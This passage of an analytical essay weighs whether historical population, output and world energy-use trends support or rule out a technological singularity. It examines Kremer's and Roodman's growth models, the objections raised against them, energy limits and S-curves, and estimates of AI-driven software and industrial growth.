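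He mainly objects to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures between 10,000 BC and 400 BC all came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The best-grounded data sets were slight evidence against a hyperbola, but he concluded that nobody knows much about growth rates before modern times. He also found that with newer data for one of its parameters, Kremer's model might no longer predict hyperbolic growth.

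This objection is serious because the evidence that population growth accelerated between the start of farming and 1700 depends on which published estimate of the population in 1 CE is right. Suppose there were 5 million people in 8000 BCE and 610 million in 1700. If there were 170 million in 1 CE, population grew 0.044% a year before that date and 0.075% a year after it, so growth accelerated. If there were 400 million, the rates are 0.055% and 0.025%, so growth slowed.

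Roodman used total output instead of population, and included random shocks in the growth process itself:

growth rate = s·Y^B + c + random shock

Here Y is world output, s and c are constants, and B has the same meaning as δ in the equation dN/dt = k·N^(1+δ), so B = 0 gives exponential growth and B = 1 gives a simple hyperbola. Kremer had added a separate error to each period. In Roodman's model, a plague or an invention also affects all later output, because it changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth rate. The model gives a probability distribution for future output instead of a single curve.

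Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is clearly below 1, which is consistent with Garfinkel's view that growth rates did not rise in proportion to size. But any B above 0 leads to a singularity, and in Roodman's model the chance of avoiding one forever was about 1 in 10^69. The standard error of the 2047 date was eight years. The next table shows how the results changed when he varied the data.

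| Data | B | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early values lowered by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early values raised by up to 170% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
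| Population since 10,000 BCE | About 0.5 | 2175 |

The date for output is fairly stable, but these checks don't address part of Garfinkel's objection. Roodman raised or lowered all the early values together, but an error in a single estimate can reverse the apparent acceleration, as the example of 1 CE shows. His output series also depends on the population data, because he had direct estimates of income per person for only a few dates before 1500 and filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose with population.

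Switching from output to population moves the date by 128 years, because population growth slowed sharply after the 1960s. The model also failed badly for income per person, where the typical simulated path became infinite by 6600 BCE.

Roodman then checked where each observation fell in the range the model had predicted from the previous one. If the model were right, the observations would be scattered evenly and in no particular order. Instead, those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were successively higher in their ranges, and those since 1960 have been successively lower. He got a similar result when he predicted each observation using only earlier data. Growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower.

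A rough calculation shows how far recent growth has departed from the model. Without shocks, the time to a singularity is 1/(B·r), where r is the current growth rate. If B is 0.55, a singularity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, requires r to be about 6.5% a year. World output grew about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Using that rate would postpone the date to about 2068, even if acceleration resumed immediately.

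In the online discussion of his findings, Garfinkel reported his own fit to population data up to 1700. His interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes the simple hyperbola (an exponent of 1) but includes exponential growth (an exponent of 0). The upper end is close to Roodman's estimate. Roodman objected that rejecting an exponent of 1 is little evidence about a singularity, because a singularity requires only an exponent above 0. He is right about the mathematics, but data that cannot distinguish 0 from 0.5 are not evidence for a singularity either.

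The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel. He accepted that the data between 1 CE and 1500 were probably too poor to use. But he argued that three separate exponentials need many more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, and that they fit very badly after 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel answered that he would not expect a transition lasting several centuries to look like a sum of exponentials. He added that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ so much that a change in growth rate from one to the next would be unsurprising.

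Christiano and Garfinkel disagree mainly about what to assume when the data are weak. Christiano gives more weight to simplicity, and Garfinkel to historians' accounts of how societies changed. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, describes past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

The most direct test would be to give the accelerating curve and the step-change model the same kind of random shocks, fit both to data up to several cutoffs and compare their forecasts. Neither study did this. Roodman rejected a model of exponential growth at one constant rate throughout history, but Garfinkel was not defending that model. The long rise and long fall in Roodman's residuals are some evidence for steps. They also mean that his singularity date depends on growth accelerating again, which it has not done since about 1960.

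### The tests applied to the largest machines

The ten points in the table of the largest single power source and world population fail most of these tests. A straight line through them on log-log axes has a slope of 2.6 and an R² of 0.83, but it predicts about 2 W for the human laborer of 8000 BCE, a fortieth of the true figure, and overestimates the waterwheel of 1700 by a factor of 67. The residuals are positive for the first two points, negative for the next four and positive for the last four, and their Durbin–Watson statistic is 0.6.

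Comparing growth rates instead of totals lowers R² to about 0.2. The power record grew fastest between 1900 and 1976, while population grew fastest between 1976 and 1984, when the power record had nearly stopped rising.

Ten points are too few to choose a better curve using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). A line with two bends, one in the eighteenth century and one in the twentieth, has about 1/250 of the squared error of a straight line. The ordinary AIC strongly favors the bent line, but the version corrected for small samples slightly favors the straight line, even though the straight line misses one point by a factor of 67.

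Forecasts from the table are also poor. A straight line fitted to the points up to 1900 predicts 1.4 MW for the largest machine of 1976, but the record was 1.3 GW, over 900 times as much. A line that also includes the 1976 point predicts 66 MW for today's population, which is too low by a factor of 27. Extending the steep slope between 1900 and 1976 gives 40 GW, which is too high by a factor of 23.

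The overall slope stays between 2.4 and 2.6 when any single point is dropped, except the laborer, whose removal raises it to 3.3. Using 400 million for the population in 1 CE hardly changes it. The average slope is therefore a reasonable summary of how much both quantities have risen, but not a reliable way to forecast the next machine.

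## Whether level energy use rules out a technological singularity

World energy use per person grew by about 2.8% a year between 1950 and 1970, but by only about 0.3% a year since then. Someone arguing against a technological singularity could cite this near-plateau, add that physical growth has limits and that growth curves usually turn out to be S-shaped, and conclude that technological progress is leveling off too.

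### Physical limits to energy use

Murphy calculates that if energy use started at 12 TW and grew by 2.3% a year, slightly below the long-run American rate, it would eventually require the Sun's whole output. After 275 years, it would reach about 7,000 TW, the amount that 20% efficient solar panels covering all land would supply. Perfectly efficient panels covering land and sea would postpone the limit to about 400 years.

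Nuclear fusion would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth has to radiate this heat into space, and radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would therefore warm the surface by about 0.7°C, and heat equal to all of it would warm the surface by about 50°C. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year from today's 19 TW, it would reach the 1% level in about 180 years and the 100% level in nearly 400.

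Murphy calls his own assumptions "deeply flawed", since he wanted to show that steady growth leads to absurd results, not to predict such growth. His calculation shows that energy use cannot keep growing for many centuries. It is much weaker evidence about the next few decades, because energy use could grow a hundredfold before reaching even the lowest of these limits.

He also estimated when world energy use might peak. He kept energy use per person constant in each of six regions, from 0.5 kW in Africa to 9.9 kW in northern America, and used a United Nations projection in which population peaks at 10.4 billion in 2086. Under these assumptions, world energy use peaks at 20.5 TW in 2061, 25 years before population, because most of the later population growth is in Africa. With lower fertility and no further gains in life expectancy, the peak is 19.0 TW in 2036.

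These peaks depend heavily on assuming that energy use per person stays constant. In the first scenario, Africa's population reaches about four billion, and at 0.5 kW each they use 2 TW. At Asia's present 1.8 kW each, they would use 7.2 TW. World energy use has also grown faster recently than the calculation implies. It grew by 1.3 to 1.7% in 2025, and at those rates it would pass 20.5 TW around 2030.

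### How much growth an S-curve leaves

Modis argues that every natural exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and he tries to estimate how much growth remains. An exponential is 15% above the corresponding S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, and he thinks most people could tell the two apart by then. A trend that still looks exponential would therefore have at least a sevenfold increase left. He also argues that a trend cannot seriously affect society until it has completed about a tenth of its growth. In his three examples, American oil production, transistors and world population, the "knee" where the effect becomes serious comes at 7 to 13% of the ceiling. A trend that has reached its knee would therefore have at most a 14-fold increase left, which he considers too little for a singularity.

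The rule has a poor record for computing. Transistor counts had passed Modis's ceiling by 2021, and the largest reached 114 billion in 2022. Modis also expected Internet use in the United States to stop at 72% of the population, but more than 90% now use it.

Modis's population curves show why the ceiling is so hard to estimate. The one fitted to 1900–2009 has a ceiling of roughly 9 billion people. The one fitted to the years 0–2000 has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. Modis acknowledges that the second figure is very uncertain, but it is about 200 times the first.

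Kurzweil points out that new technologies can also start new S-curves. Modis replies that the series of small curves follows a larger S-curve, which must level off too. He is probably right for any physical quantity, but we can't tell from this how high the larger curve will go. Even a 14-fold increase might be enough for a technological singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires only superhuman intelligence. An S-curve of machine ability could level off well above the human level.

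### The plateau as a sign of collapse

In *The Olduvai Theory*, the electrical engineer Duncan (2005) used the same plateau to predict the end of industrial civilization. In his data, energy production per person from oil, gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric sources grew 3.7% a year from 1945 to 1970, 1.7% a year in the 1970s and not at all from 1979 to 2003. He defined industrial civilization as the period when energy per person is above 30% of its maximum, and expected it to last from 1930 to about 2030.

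Duncan predicted that the decline would begin around 2008. He doubted that indebted countries could raise the $15 trillion of energy investment that the IEA considered necessary by 2030. He expected electricity grids to fail permanently, one region after another, and population to fall as a result.

| Quantity | Duncan's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per person after about 2008 | Steep fall | Rose from about 2.0 kW in 2000 to 2.3 kW in 2025 |
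| Population in 2015 | Peak of 6.9 billion | About 7.4 billion and rising |
| Population in 2027 | 5.3 billion | Already 8.3 billion in 2026 |
| Energy per person in 2030 | 30% of its maximum | Would require a fall of about 26% a year from 2026 |

The plateau is equally consistent with later growth, decline or no change, although Duncan counted it as confirmation of his theory. He based his prediction of a collapse on his views about investment and power grids, not on the shape of the curve. The geophysicist M. King Hubbert, whom Duncan cites as a predecessor, had also sketched a collapse. Between 1949 and 1976, Hubbert moved the peak in energy per person from the year 2400 to 2360 and then to 2150, which shows how little the data determined the date.

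### Energy and what people do with it

The argument from the plateau also needs a premise that its supporters rarely defend, which is that energy per person measures technological capability. Duncan quotes a law of cultural development from the anthropologist Leslie White that includes a second factor. White wrote in 1943 that culture develops when people harness more energy per person, when they use it more efficiently, or both. In simplified form:

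capability = energy × results per unit of energy

The growth rates of the two factors approximately add together. Duncan used only the first factor and noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had measured the world's overall energy efficiency over time.

In computing, efficiency has grown far faster than energy use. Sandberg's *Energy requirements of the singularity* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 58% a year, while computations per joule grew 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. At these rates, capacity would increase about a hundredfold in a decade while the energy used for computing rose by only 17%. A plot of energy use would show almost none of that progress.

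Forecasts based on the energy use of existing computers can therefore be badly wrong. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 TW, about half of all the power people use. He calculated that matching the brain's 10 W would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or about 120 years.

Sandberg answers Krauss in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. At the average efficiency of computers when he was writing, 10 TW would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. He adds that a machine need not use as much energy as a person for the same task. A person takes an hour to sort a thousand items, but a computer does it quickly because it represents the items much more compactly.

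Hardware has also become much more energy-efficient. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, describes a current AI server that performs 30 quadrillion operations a second on about 12 kW, or 2.5 trillion operations per joule. At that efficiency, 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second would need 160 MW, about 60,000 times less than Krauss's figure. The comparison is rough, because these are simple 8-bit operations and the server rarely runs at full speed.

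Physical limits leave room for computers to become more energy-efficient. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If each operation erases a hundred bits, the server uses about a million times the minimum energy per operation.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a task needs, so they save energy even on the same chips. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency in AI improves about sixfold a year. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities, though he still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. As chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, he has access to data that outsiders lack.

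According to Kaplan, training most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text. Performing 10²⁶ operations on Binder's server at 40% of full speed would use about 28 gigawatt-hours, which one generating unit at Taishan produces in 16 hours. Experiments and running the finished models take additional energy, but training one model uses far too little energy to see on a plot of world energy use.

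Even all data centers together use a small share of the world's energy, though they can strain a local grid long before they affect the world curve. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA put their electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The 2024 figure is an average of 47 GW, about 0.25% of the 19 TW of primary energy people use. A tenfold increase would add about 2% to that total, not much more than world energy use grew in 2025.

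### Faster progress in software

Level energy use is weaker evidence against the claim that software progress will accelerate than against the claims that physical output will grow much faster or that growth will have no limit.

In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2019) argues that AI could bring back the feedback that once accelerated growth. The feedback between population and technology broke down after about 1960, as birth rates fell and economic growth no longer led to more researchers. If computers could do research, a richer world could buy more of them, and their discoveries would make it richer still. Alexander calls the argument very speculative.

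The energy needed for such researchers is uncertain but might be modest. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain, which takes 400 W on the current server. Ten million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, would then need 4 GW, slightly more than the two Taishan units produce. But Carlsmith's range covers four powers of ten. At a hundred times the central estimate, the same workforce would need 400 GW, more than eight times what all data centers used in 2024. Enough computing power also doesn't guarantee that anyone can write the software.

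The feedback can even work without any increase in energy use. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers and that A, the level of technology in Kremer's research equation, is the efficiency of its algorithms. The number of AI researchers the computers can run is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k·A^(ψ + φ)

where k is a constant, and ψ and φ again measure the effects of additional researchers and of existing technology. This equation has a singularity date if ψ + φ is greater than 1. Energy use is constant throughout, so a plot of energy against population would show nothing unusual.

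In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the growth assumptions behind this claim lack support, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He gives four further reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, physical constraints limit growth, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

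His main example of ideas becoming harder to find is the semiconductor industry. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell 18-fold, so the industry needed 18 times as much research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. But this example damages Alexander's argument less than it seems to, because the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would have grown far more than the 18-fold needed. With ψ at 1, these figures imply a φ of about 0.8, so the sum is well above 1.

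Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be made faster and the rest cannot. However much that nine-tenths improves, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. AI research could face a similar limit, because researchers often have to train large models to test their ideas, and additional AI researchers would have to share the same computers.

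Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so some of the measured algorithmic progress may depend on growing computing power. That dependence would make rapid progress on fixed hardware less likely. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because he guesses that AI companies measure progress over only a few months at a time, but he asks them to publish the data needed to check.

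Thorstad's evidence on intelligence is mixed. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. On the Elo scale for chess, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so the odds rise exponentially when the rating rises linearly.

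Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would be much better evidence than energy use, but they are hard to obtain and interpret. The evaluation group METR studied this speedup at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR says much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

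Thorstad is right that rapid past growth is not enough to show that growth will continue over many orders of magnitude. By the same standard, level energy use does not rule out a singularity without evidence that software progress depends on using much more energy.

### Faster growth of physical output

Energy data are far more relevant to factories, robots and buildings, because making them takes a lot of energy. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that rapid physical growth will follow a rapid improvement in AI but proceed more slowly than that improvement. In the first stage it describes, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the next stage, robot factories reproduce themselves about once a year.

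Binder uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With existing production methods, the economy could double in about a year if all output were reinvested, or in around two years if people consumed part of it. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that AI will not fully automate the economy. He accepts that they may be right, but considers this a question about technology rather than economics.

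An economy of this kind would need much more energy, and building the energy supply itself takes energy. The energy payback time, T, is how long a power source needs to produce the energy used to build it. If all of its output goes into building more power sources, its growth rate λ cannot be higher than

λ = 1/T

and the shortest possible doubling time is about 0.69·T. For an economy powered by today's solar technology, Binder puts the payback time of electricity generation at 1.57 years, so its energy supply could not double in less than about 13 months.

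He then designs a solar power system for the fastest possible growth. Its panels are thin plastic films that last only a year and weigh about 100 grams per square meter. A square meter takes 4.08 million joules to make and delivers an average of 40 W, so it takes 28 hours to deliver the energy used to make it. Including cables, batteries and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line raises that time to 10.4 days.

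The factories and machines that make the system also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most of them are new, so they have had little time to repay that energy. Binder accounts for this with a second term, where λ is the growth rate per day:

10.4·λ + 154·λ² = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for construction and processing delays raises the doubling time to 16 days.

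Binder treats this as an upper limit on speed. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. He says robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains than solar panels, could be a tighter constraint. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considered advanced chips the most likely bottleneck. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

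Level energy use is good evidence that this kind of physical growth has not begun, but weak evidence that it never will. Binder treats energy production as probably the best single measure of an economy's size. He finds that energy production could double within about four years of full automation, but not within the first two. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, more than ten times the rate in 2025. Growth that fast would be clear in world energy data, but only after the AI that caused it was already in use.

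### Growth without a limit

Energy payback limits the supply's growth rate, and available land limits its eventual size. Covering all land with Binder's panels would provide about 6,000 TW, close to Murphy's figure. Reaching that from 19 TW takes a little over eight doublings, or about 250 years at 2.3% growth a year, about eight years if supply doubled every year, and between four and five months if it doubled every 16 days. Reserves of some materials in Binder's design, such as iodine, would run out at around 100 TW unless people found new sources or substitutes. Very fast growth would therefore reach Murphy's limits sooner, but its curve would still be S-shaped.

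Expanding into space would raise the limit but not remove it. In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg uses a physical limit on the information a system can store, which is proportional to the system's mass times its radius. A civilization cannot expand faster than light, so after t years its radius is at most proportional to t, the mass within reach to t³, and the information it can store to t⁴. This limit grows by about 4% a year after a century and 1% a year after four centuries, so neither exponential nor hyperbolic growth could continue indefinitely.
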